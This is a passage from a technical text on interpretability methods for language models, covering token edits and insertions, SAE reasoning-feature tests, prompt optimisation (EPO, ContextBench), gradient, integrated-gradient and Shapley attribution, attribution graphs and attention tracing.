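For other texts, it is safer to edit the list of tokens than the text. The researcher splits the original into tokens, replaces one with another single token, and keeps the rest. But this can create a sequence that the model would never receive in practice. For example, if the researcher replaces "iff" in " E|iff|el" with another fragment, the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) might divide the resulting string differently. To check for this, the researcher can turn the edited list back into text and split it again. If this produces the same list, the model could receive that sequence in ordinary use.

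Before comparing activations, the researcher should check that both versions have the same number of tokens and differ only at the intended places, and that the firing token is identical and in the same position. These checks are easy to automate and can run on every pair.

When no alternative has the right length, a replacement that is one token shorter can be combined with an extra neutral token earlier in the text. This keeps the firing token in its original position, although the tokens between the neutral token and the replacement still shift. The effect of the shift alone can be measured by adding the neutral token to the original text, much as Gao and colleagues did with padding. The shift may be harmless. When Yao and colleagues put a word such as "Apparently" in front of their sentences, every later token moved, but the circuit's score only fell from 83 to 81 per cent, though that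 result applies to one circuit in one model.

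## Inserting tokens and writing counterexamples

Deleting or replacing a token can show that the token is necessary for a neuron to fire in a particular text. A researcher can test whether certain tokens are enough to make the neuron fire by inserting them into an unrelated text and measuring the activation. Suppose a neuron fires at "Prize" in texts that also contain "Nobel" and "laureate". If it fires when someone adds "Nobel Prize" to a paragraph about plumbing, those two words are enough in that paragraph, even without "laureate".

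The researcher should insert the firing token both with and without its usual context. If "Prize" alone makes the neuron fire in the plumbing paragraph, the neuron needs no particular context there. If the neuron fires on "Nobel Prize" but not on "Prize" alone, the activation depends on "Nobel".

If inserting a token fails to activate the neuron, the result is harder to interpret. The token may activate the neuron only in combination with another, like the toy neuron's cues, or the new text may contain tokens that inhibit the neuron. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the neuron doesn't depend on the token until the researcher has tried several texts and combinations of tokens.

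### Choosing candidate reasoning features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used insertion in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* to test claims that certain SAE features represent reasoning. Earlier researchers had often found such features by comparing activations on texts that work through a problem step by step with activations on other texts, then picking the features with the largest difference. But step-by-step solutions also use words like "wait", "but" and "let's" much more often, so a feature that detects only the word "wait" could be mistaken for a reasoning feature.

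Ma and colleagues chose their candidates in the same way. Their reasoning texts came from two collections, one of worked solutions to difficult maths problems and one of step-by-step answers to questions on many subjects. The other texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, cut every text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Then they calculated Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

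d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / pooled standard deviation,

where the pooled standard deviation measures how much activations vary within the groups. For each model, layer and reasoning collection, the 100 features with the highest d became the candidates.

The average d of these candidates ranged from 0.675 to 1.043. If activations followed a normal distribution, a random reasoning text would activate such a feature more strongly than a random non-reasoning text 68 to 77 per cent of the time. Many candidates were therefore far from perfect detectors of reasoning text even without inserted tokens.

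The selection also limits what the experiment can find. An excerpt of 64 tokens contains only a few sentences, so a feature that responds when a long solution runs into a contradiction would probably not become a candidate. The two reasoning collections produced mostly different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, the two lists of 100 shared only 11 to 32 features. This suggests that many candidates reflect the style of one collection, although maths problems and general questions may also require different kinds of reasoning.

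### Injecting tokens

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues listed the single tokens, pairs and triples on which its average activation was highest in the reasoning texts. They inserted some of these into 500 non-reasoning texts and compared the results with 500 unmodified ones. They tried eight strategies, such as putting three top tokens at the start of the text, scattering them through it, replacing random words with them, and inserting pairs or triples. Some strategies also added the words that usually come before a token.

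They then calculated d again, this time between the injected and the unmodified texts. The strategy with the largest effect determined the feature's class. A feature is "token-driven" if d is at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "weakly token-driven" from 0.2 to 0.5. If d is below 0.2 or the difference is not statistically significant, the feature is "context-dependent". The table shows how many of the 100 candidates fell into each class in six of the 22 configurations, which differ in model, layer, reasoning collection or method of ranking the candidates.

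| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Maths | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Maths | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Maths | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
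| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

In the 14 main configurations, between 45 and 90 per cent of candidates responded at least weakly to injected tokens. Gemma 3 12B at layer 22 was the most resistant, with 55 context-dependent features. In the additional experiments, the share ranged from 43 per cent in the two Gemma 2 models to 96 per cent in Gemma 3 4B with a different ranking method.

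These percentages include the weak class, where the effect is slight. At d = 0.2, a random injected text would have a higher activation than a random unmodified one only about 56 per cent of the time, again assuming normal distributions. Without the weak class, the range for the main configurations falls to between 29 and 75 per cent, and the figure for Gemma 2 2B in the table falls from 43 per cent to 8. The evidence that single words activate the candidates is therefore strong for Gemma 3 4B but thin for Gemma 2 2B.

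Classifying each feature by its strongest effect also makes token dependence easier to find. Eight attempts would seldom produce a d of 0.2 by chance, because with 500 texts in each group the standard error of d is only about 0.06. A bigger concern is that each strategy changes the text in other ways too. Putting tokens at the start, for example, moves every later token, and this was the most effective strategy for about 70 per cent of features in the configuration where Ma and colleagues compared the strategies. Because the comparison texts are unmodified, d includes any effect of the disruption. Inserting arbitrary tokens into a third group of texts would separate that effect from the effect of the chosen tokens, which matters most for features near the 0.2 threshold.

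Cohen's d also does not measure how close activations on injected texts come to those on real reasoning. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on unmodified texts, 550 on injected texts and 558 on reasoning texts. Ma and colleagues describe this as parity, which is surprising because more features resisted injection here than in any other main configuration. A few features with very large activations probably account for most of these means. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so injection closed only about a third of the gap between medians.

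The injected tokens are the ones on which the feature fires most strongly, and the score is the highest activation anywhere in the text. The test therefore mainly shows whether these tokens still activate the feature outside their usual context. A token-driven feature might fire at "wait" almost anywhere. If a feature also needs context, that context could be a set phrase rather than anything to do with reasoning.

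### Counterexamples from a language model

To find out what the context-dependent features respond to, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro try to refute the idea that these features track reasoning. They tested up to 20 features per configuration. For each feature, Gemini received the top tokens and several reasoning texts with the activation at each token, and hypothesized what pattern the feature responds to. It then wrote five texts that fit the pattern but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning texts.

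A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's activation on it exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three of each. It then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B fires at "I" in "First, I need to". It responded just as strongly to text beginning "First, I need to wipe the table" as to text that starts solving a problem. It did not respond to a paraphrased sum about marbles beginning "Start by noting the 7 marbles".

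Gemini's description of this feature as a detector for the whole phrase "First, I need to" cannot be right, because "need to" comes after the firing token. The feature must depend on "First," or on something earlier, such as the start of the text. Like other rewrites, the counterexamples change too many words at once to distinguish between these possibilities.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. The result was the same for another 117 features from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Most of the features seemed to respond to stock phrases for planning or to a formal, explanatory style.

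Three counterexamples of each kind are enough to refute the claim that a feature fires on all reasoning and nothing else. They do not show how often the feature would be wrong on ordinary text, because Gemini wrote its texts to be counterexamples and could try up to 50 of each kind. The search was usually short, though. Of the 153 features for which the paper gives the number of rounds, three-quarters needed at most two rounds (ten texts of each kind), and only three took all ten rounds.

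The verdicts also depend on what counts as reasoning. One supposed false positive describes someone checking the recommended pressure and looking for a tyre that seems low, to work out whether a car's tyres are properly inflated. Many people would call that reasoning. Some of the paraphrases keep only the result of the thinking. In one original text, the writer plans how to approach a question about AI ethics, but the paraphrase just states that the risks are greatest during data collection. A feature that tracks explicit planning should respond to the tyre text and not to this paraphrase, yet both results count against it. Gemini both wrote the texts and judged the feature, so an independent reader might have reached a different verdict in cases like these.

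### What counts as a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, not respond to typical reasoning phrases in text without reasoning, and remain stable when the reasoning is reworded. They acknowledge that this definition is strict. A feature that fires whenever a writer abandons a plan would fail the second condition if it also fired at the word "wait" in text without reasoning. Injecting a cue shows that it is sufficient to activate a feature, but other inputs may also be sufficient.

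They also limit their conclusions to single features chosen by contrast. Their results do not rule out features that mix cues with aspects of reasoning, or reasoning that the model spreads over many features or represents nonlinearly. The experiment does establish that a large difference in activation between reasoning texts and other texts is poor evidence that a feature represents reasoning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes only that such tests can challenge the label of abstract reasoning.

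### Why sparsity could favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might learn cues instead of reasoning. They write the internal vector for a reasoning text as h = a·v₁ + b·g. Here v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and g is a random vector spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, which represents the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. A sparse code assigns a value to each direction and pays a penalty of λ times the total size of the values. If the directions are perpendicular, the best code moves every value towards zero by λ/2 and drops any that are smaller than that. The cue keeps a − λ/2, but the rest of the vector consists of many small values, most of which disappear. The theorem states that the expected squared length of what remains of b·g is at most

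b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

For example, if a and b are 1, λ is 0.5 and there are 100 other directions, the cue keeps three-quarters of its size, while at most 1.4 per cent of the expected squared length of the rest remains.

The result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. In this model, reasoning texts share only the cue, because g averages to zero and varies equally in all its directions. If they also shared a direction for, say, revising a plan, the sparse code would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The theorem therefore describes one way an SAE could lose reasoning, but it doesn't show that language models represent reasoning without a stable direction. Ma and colleagues call the model intentionally simplified and use it only to motivate their experiments.

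### Follow-up tests

The counterexample stage asks whether any paraphrases silence a feature, but not whether the feature generally survives paraphrasing. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated the injection test on 100 features in the DeepSeek model and added a more graded paraphrase test with two controls. One control is an unrelated text, and the other is a shuffled copy of the original, which has the same tokens in a different order. They measured how much of the activation each altered text retains:

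retention = (activation on altered text − activation on unrelated text) / (activation on original − activation on unrelated text).

A feature's score is its median retention under paraphrase minus its median retention under shuffling. A positive score means the feature retains more of its activation when the wording changes than when the word order is lost. The median score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent class. Features that responded less to injected tokens therefore also tended to retain more activation under paraphrase, relative to shuffling. Classifying features only as genuine or not genuine hides this difference.

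Lin and colleagues also used gradients to measure how widely the influence on an activation is spread over the preceding tokens. The context-dependent feature had the wider spread in 73 to 84 per cent of comparisons with a token-driven feature, depending on the layer. But the averages were close. At layer 19, they were equivalent to an even spread over about 21 tokens for token-driven features and 26 for context-dependent ones. By this measure, even features that respond to a few injected words are sensitive to much of their context.

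The choice of SAE may also matter. An ordinary SAE must reconstruct the vector at each token, which rewards it for recording the exact words. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained SAEs on vectors averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. It then tested features for backtracking, in which a writer abandons one plan for another. Backtracking can occur without the word "wait", as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another."

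The best feature from one of the new SAEs detected backtracking in 66 per cent of test passages that kept the backtracking but had no such cue words. The corresponding features from two token-level SAEs detected it in less than 5 per cent. This supports the suspicion that ordinary SAE features rely on cues, but it also suggests that the model contains information about backtracking that a different SAE can extract. The test was easier than Gemini's, because Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of rewritten passages instead of searching for texts that would defeat the new feature. The feature also has no single firing token, so a researcher who deletes or inserts tokens has to measure the effect on the whole passage.

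### Searching for texts that activate a neuron

To insert tokens, a researcher must already suspect which ones matter. A researcher with no such suspicion can have a program search for a text that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. Image-model researchers have long done this by gradually adjusting an image's pixels. Text is harder to adjust because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. In 2018, Poerner, Roth and Schütze used an approximation that lets the program work with mixtures of tokens. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that this approach had moderate success on small models, but that a similar attempt on BERT failed.

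Thompson and colleagues work with whole tokens instead. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for the text t that maximises

f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of t),

where f(t) is the activation and cross-entropy measures how improbable a language model finds each token given the ones before it. The second term penalises gibberish, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. EPO keeps eight texts at a time, each with a different λ. In every round, it uses gradients to estimate which substitutions would help, creates 32 variants of each text by changing one token, and keeps the best variant for each λ. The result is a range of texts, from fluent ones with moderate activations to strange ones with very high activations.

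One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to "for example" and "i.e.", which corpus examples could also have shown. Searching with EPO showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and that "i.e. for example" activates it more strongly than either phrase alone. People rarely write the two together, so a corpus would be unlikely to reveal that their effects add up. But the search is unreliable, since the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs from different starting texts. The result applies only to the neuron's highest activations, because many unrelated texts produce activations of up to 5.

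### ContextBench

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of generating such texts for 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose features that vary in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages.

They tested EPO and two extensions of it. EPO-Assist periodically prompts GPT-4o to write new texts based on the best ones so far. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens with the highest activations, along with some random ones, and has another language model fill in the rest. For comparison, they used GCG, an older search method with no penalty for gibberish, and GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o was given the feature's description and top corpus examples. The table gives results for the 102 Gemma features, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The middle column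 gives the average activation as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation on corpus text.

| Method | Average activation | Features on which it beat the corpus examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 96% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
| Corpus examples | 0.85 | – |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 17% |

The percentages are more trustworthy than the averages. No corpus example should score above 1, but one scored 35, so the recorded maximum must have been far too low for at least one feature. The fluency limit is also loose, since a cross-entropy of 9 means the model gives a typical token a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Thompson and colleagues, who used a different model and shorter texts, put the limit for normal text at about 6.

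Some generated texts corrected misleading impressions of features. The corpus examples for one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO's texts mentioning famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature had a misleading description on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o wrote texts based on this description, and they barely activated the feature. The EPO methods found that it mostly fires on the number "1".

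An optimised text can also separate words that always occur together in a corpus, such as "Nobel" and "laureate" in the earlier example. The fluency penalty partly discourages this because it favours words that normally go together. Researchers can run the search with both a weak and a strong penalty and compare the resulting texts.

EPO takes a lot of computing time because, unlike a corpus search, it has to start again for each feature. With the settings in *ContextBench*, three runs for one Gemma feature take about eight minutes on a single GPU, so all 16,384 features of one SAE would take about 90 days. The method therefore suits a researcher who wants to examine a few features closely.

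Even a successful search leaves incidental tokens in the text, because EPO keeps any token that does no harm. To find the essential ones, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 promising replacements at each position and recorded the largest and smallest drops in activation. If even the best replacement causes a large drop, the activation probably depends on that exact token. If the worst replacement eliminates the activation but the best one hardly changes it, the neuron responds to some alternatives at that position but not others. A layer 2 neuron in Pythia-12B depended only on tokens near the end of the text, whereas neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones.

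## Attributing an activation to tokens by gradients and decomposition

EPO uses gradients to pick promising token substitutions, then runs the model on each one. A researcher can avoid most of those runs by using gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to an activation, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Researchers call this division of an activation among the tokens an attribution. It takes much less compute than editing the tokens one by one, but each token's share comes from a formula instead of a measured change, and different formulas can give the same token very different shares.

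### Gradient times input

A neuron's activation a is a function of the embeddings e_1, ..., e_t of all tokens up to the firing token, and the gradient ∂a/∂e_i describes how a responds to tiny changes in e_i. Gradient times input combines the two:

score(i) = e_i · ∂a/∂e_i.

If a depended linearly on e_i, this score would equal the drop in activation when e_i becomes zero. For a real neuron, it estimates that drop, assuming that the slope at the original text stays the same all the way to zero. A negative score suggests that the token inhibits the neuron.

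Some methods measure a token's influence using only the length of the gradient, which shows how much a small nudge of fixed size to the token's embedding could change the result. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to a model's predictions. In one example, the prediction that a person is "liberal" depends most on the token "Columbia". The same calculation works with a neuron's activation as the target, but a length is never negative, so the length cannot distinguish tokens that excite the neuron from tokens that inhibit it.

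Both scores fail where the activation is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the function from 1 to 0.

The toy neuron behaves the same way when all three cues are present. If each cue can be present to any degree from 0 to 1, s is the sum of the three degrees, and the activation stops changing once s passes 2. At s = 3 the gradient is therefore zero, and so is every cue's score. Zero is the correct estimate of the effect of deleting one cue, since the other two keep the activation unchanged. For the same reason, neither the gradient nor single deletions reveal the redundancy.

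### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat region by averaging over many inputs. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline e′, an input that represents the absence of information. It moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line and collects the gradients along the way:

IG(i) = (e_i − e′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂a/∂e_i, taken at e′ + α(e − e′), dα.

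For the toy neuron with an empty baseline, s = 3α. The activation rises only while s is between 1 and 2, or α is between 1/3 and 2/3. The slope is 1 on that third of the path and 0 elsewhere, so each cue gets 1/3. The shares add up to 1, the difference between the activation on the text and on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that it holds for integrated gradients.

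Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a cost among the players who caused it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the formula, which for n tokens is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all sets S of the other tokens, and v(S) is the activation when only the tokens in S are present. An equivalent procedure is to add the tokens one at a time, record how much the activation rises when token i is added, and average over all orders. In the toy neuron, the second cue added raises the activation from 0 to 1, and the others don't change it. Each cue is second in two of the six orders, so its share is again 1/3.

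The two methods must agree here because both give equal shares to interchangeable inputs, such as these cues, and the shares must add up to 1. They can disagree when the inputs differ. For example, if a function returns the smaller of two numbers, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Shapley values give each number half the credit because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have increased. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

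A share of 1/3 also gives little information about how the cues combine. The table shows the results of applying the methods to the four rules from the beginning. In the last three, the activation rises steadily as the decisive cue arrives.

| Rule | Drop after deleting one cue | Gradient times input, per cue | Integrated gradients or Shapley, per cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
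| Any one cue is enough | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Any two cues are enough (the toy neuron) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| All three cues needed | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Unlike the gradient or a single deletion, the averaged methods can distinguish a redundant cue from an irrelevant one. But they give the same scores whether any one cue is enough or all are needed. In the last row, the gradient-times-input scores sum to 3 for an activation of 1, so they are not strictly shares of the activation.

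### What counts as absent

The shares depend on the baseline, much as the effect of a swap depends on the replacement. If the baseline for the toy neuron already contains "import", then "import" gets no credit, because both texts contain it, and "class" and "return" get 1/2 each. If the baseline lacks only "return", the activation is 1 on both texts and every cue gets 0. The share of "class" can therefore be 1/3, 1/2 or 0.

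For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using the zero vector for every embedding as the baseline, and they advise checking that the output at this baseline is close to zero. However, no token has that embedding, and the points between the baseline and the input do not correspond to real tokens either. A matched sentence is a more natural baseline when one exists. If the baseline sentence has "guard" in place of "guards", the attribution explains only the response to the plural.

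Computing Shapley values requires a way to fill in the tokens missing from each set. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ones: drawing substitutes at random, drawing substitutes that fit the tokens still present, and generating them from a causal model of the data. Substitutes that fit the context look the most natural, but they can reintroduce the problem of correlated words. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 when "Nobel" is present and 0 otherwise, and that "Nobel" and "laureate" always occur together in the corpus, in 1 per cent of texts. Given "laureate", the sampler always restores "Nobel", so either word alone raises the expected activation from 0.06 to 6. Each word therefore gets a share of about 3, although "laureate" has no effect on the neuron.

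Sundararajan and Najmi prove the same point with a function of two variables that ignores one of them. When the two variables are correlated in the data, the ignored one can still receive half the credit. If a fixed baseline fills in the missing values instead, a variable the function ignores always gets zero credit.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Gradient times input takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. Integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. For a text of 100 tokens, estimating Shapley values takes about 100 runs for each random order of the tokens, so averaging over 50 orders takes about 5,000 runs. Deleting each token once takes 100. Many of the Shapley runs also use mixtures of the text and the baseline that may never have appeared in training.

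Gradient times input takes the least compute of these methods and is sometimes good enough. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests how well several methods rank the components of a model, with higher scores for rankings that preserve more of its performance. On four subject-verb agreement tasks, gradient times input scored between 1.10 and 1.26, almost the same as integrated gradients. On four arithmetic tasks, it scored 0.14 each time, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. These are rankings of components, not tokens, but they suggest that a method's success on one kind of text is weak evidence that it will work on another.

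### Attribution graphs

A single score per token adds up the token's effects on the neuron through every route, whereas an attribution graph represents the routes separately. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) developed such graphs at Anthropic and applied them to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method treats the attention weights and the scaling factors in layer normalisation as constants. Both depend on the text, but they are known numbers once the model has run on it. With these values fixed, each attention head just multiplies the value vectors by fixed weights and adds them up, so the neuron's input w_in · r splits exactly into a sum of contributions.

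For example, suppose a neuron fires at "Peace" in "the Nobel Peace", and a head at "Peace" gives weights of 0.8 to "Nobel", 0.1 to "the" and 0.1 to "Peace". The three tokens' value vectors have components of 2.5, −1 and 0 along the direction w_in. "Nobel" therefore contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 through this head, and "the" contributes −0.1. The embedding of "Peace" contributes another 1.1 directly through the residual stream, for a total of 3. With a bias of −1, the activation is 2.

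In a deeper model, much of the input comes from units in earlier layers. The graph has a node for each of them, and an edge from one node to another has the weight

(activation of the source) × (fixed linear weight from source to target).

The researcher divides the target's input among earlier units and token embeddings, then does the same for each of those units, and so on back to the tokens. The contributions have signs, so a path can show inhibition as well as excitation.

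Keeping paths separate helps with the toy neuron. At s = 3, each cue contributes +1 through the neuron that computes ReLU(s − 1) and −1 through the one that computes ReLU(s − 2). These contributions cancel, so each token's total is zero, as with the plain gradient, and the whole activation of 1 is attributed to the biases. But a researcher who looks at the paths in the graph before summing them can see that the cues are involved.

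Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a single learned substitute for all the MLP layers. They add error nodes to make up the difference between the substitute and the real model. These nodes have no inputs, so credit that reaches them can't be traced back to the tokens. When Claude received a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace which words had led it to refuse. The graphs are also very large. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, but it also reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth.

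### Tracing circuits through neurons

Arora and colleagues build their graphs from the model's own neurons, so they need no transcoder or error nodes. Because neurons in current models are not linear, their method, RelP, compensates for the lack of a transcoder by holding more quantities fixed.

The Swish function, also called SiLU, is x multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP fixes that factor at its value on the text, which turns the function into a straight line through zero. In a gated neuron, the activation is a product, p × q. Gradient times input gives p × q to each factor, which counts the activation twice, so RelP halves the gradient at each product. It then multiplies each neuron's activation by the adjusted gradient of the output. This takes one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients that Arora and colleagues compared it with takes ten.

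The scores were tested on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with four types of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars" followed by "have" or "has". For each type, the neurons were ranked on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in grammatical number, and the ranking was evaluated on 40 other pairs. The test of whether the top neurons are sufficient replaced all other neurons' activations with averages and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. The test of whether they are necessary replaced the top neurons' activations instead.

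A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and results on both tests were nearly perfect with about 200. Neuron circuits were as compact as SAE feature circuits only with RelP, not with integrated gradients. How neurons were defined mattered even more. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, which many earlier studies had used, were about 100 times larger than circuits built from activations just after the nonlinearity.

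A second experiment shows how a neuron can depend on a token whose meaning seems quite different from the neuron's. Arora and colleagues put 50 questions to Llama, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can reach the answer, "Austin", by first identifying the state as Texas. RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for saying "Austin".

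The Texas group has two neurons, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21. The word "Texas" does not appear in the question, so these neurons must respond to Texas through "Dallas". When the researchers suppressed the group, the model named the capitals of other states, which supports the label. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer; the exception was the group for the general idea of a state. The labels come from the automatic descriptions by Choi and colleagues, so they share the weaknesses of descriptions based on top-activating examples. The 23 neurons are also the ones that were easiest to name.

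### Describing neurons by their token attributions

The scores in these circuits attribute the model's answer to neurons. To attribute a neuron's activation to tokens, a researcher can apply the same calculation with the neuron as the target. *ADAG*, by the same research group, does this for every neuron in a circuit by calculating gradient times input for each token under RelP's rules, excluding the start token.

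These scores can be used to measure how far back in the text a neuron's activation depends on tokens. For 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the researchers took 1,000 web texts, each cut to 128 tokens, and found the 20 examples with the strongest positive activations and the 20 with the strongest negative ones. They then calculated how much of the attribution fell on the 8 preceding tokens. These 8 tokens accounted for the activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share of the attribution fell on tokens further back.

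ADAG also uses the attribution scores to write descriptions. It groups neurons that depend on similar tokens and have similar effects on the output, then averages the attributions within each group. It marks the tokens with high attributions in each text, whereas ordinary pipelines mark the tokens on which a neuron fires. A language model then writes descriptions, and a simulator scores them as in OpenAI's pipeline, but by how well they predict attributions instead of activations.

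On eight groups from the Texas circuit, the language model's descriptions scored 0.774 on average, and those of a human expert with the same information scored 0.779. The gap was much larger on some individual groups. For the Dallas group the language model scored 0.941 and the expert 0.784, while for the group that promotes "Austin" the language model scored 0.437 and the expert 0.665. ADAG describes each group's effect on the output separately, and on those descriptions the language model scored clearly higher (0.812 against 0.648).

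The comparison favours the language model a little, because it wrote 20 descriptions for each group and only the best one counted. More importantly, the score measures how well a description fits the attributions. If the attributions credit the wrong tokens, a description that fits them will still score highly.

### Tokens that only direct attention

Attribution methods that hold the attention weights fixed fail most predictably when a token affects which positions the model attends to but passes on no content of its own. They assign such a token zero attribution.

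Suppose a text begins "Red, blue. The second colour" and the neuron fires on "colour". An early head copies "second" to the position of "colour". A later head uses it in its query and gives 0.99 of its attention to "blue" and 0.01 to "red". The neuron responds only to the value vector of "blue", which contributes 1 per unit of attention, so its activation is 0.99. Attribution with the attention weights held fixed assigns all 0.99 to "blue" and 0 to "second". But replacing "second" with "first" swaps the weights and lowers the activation to 0.01, so "second" is as essential as "blue" by the replacement test.

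Backpropagating through the attention weights does not fully solve the problem. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the softmax is almost flat, so small changes to the query hardly change the weights. In this example, gradient times input would give "second" a score of about 0.05, although replacing it lowers the neuron's activation by 0.98. Integrated gradients would do better. Scaling only the copied information about "second" down to zero would leave the two colours with equal weights, and "second" would get a score of 0.49.

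Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap in real prompts. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to it. The reason presumably involves the first "Aunt", which matches the last word of the prompt. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option's letter but omits the step that identifies 1945 as correct. They write that this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

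In another example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" all get credit, but "National" gets almost none. They suspect that "National" mainly influences the attention patterns, though it could also be incidental, since the N is already there. Only editing the word could show which explanation is right.

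### Explaining the attention scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover the missing step. Before the softmax, the score between two positions is a dot product of a query and a key, and both are linear in the residual stream. If the stream at each position is a sum of SAE features, a bias and an error, the score splits exactly into a sum over pairs:

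score = Σ f_i f_j (d_i · W d_j) + terms with biases and errors.

Here f_i and d_i are the value and direction of a feature at the query position, f_j and d_j are those of a feature at the key position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. For the text about colours, a large term might pair a feature for a request for the second item with a feature for being the second item. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, to identify which heads need explaining.

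In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the key inputs of between 3 and 10 per cent of the heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change that many heads because when one stopped attending, others compensated. When they held the remaining attention patterns fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

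A question about bananas shows more clearly how a word can matter through attention. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the graph leads back to features on "banana", which do not explain why the answers differ. The difference comes from the attention heads that carry the information, since one set attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match and another set does so when they don't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

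This method still explains only the attention scores. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a token can gain attention because the scores of other tokens fell, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find these cases. The number of terms is also a difficulty, since a single head has 10,000 feature pairs when 100 features are active at each of two positions. To get each token's share, the researcher still has to divide each pair's credit between its two features and trace each feature back to the input.

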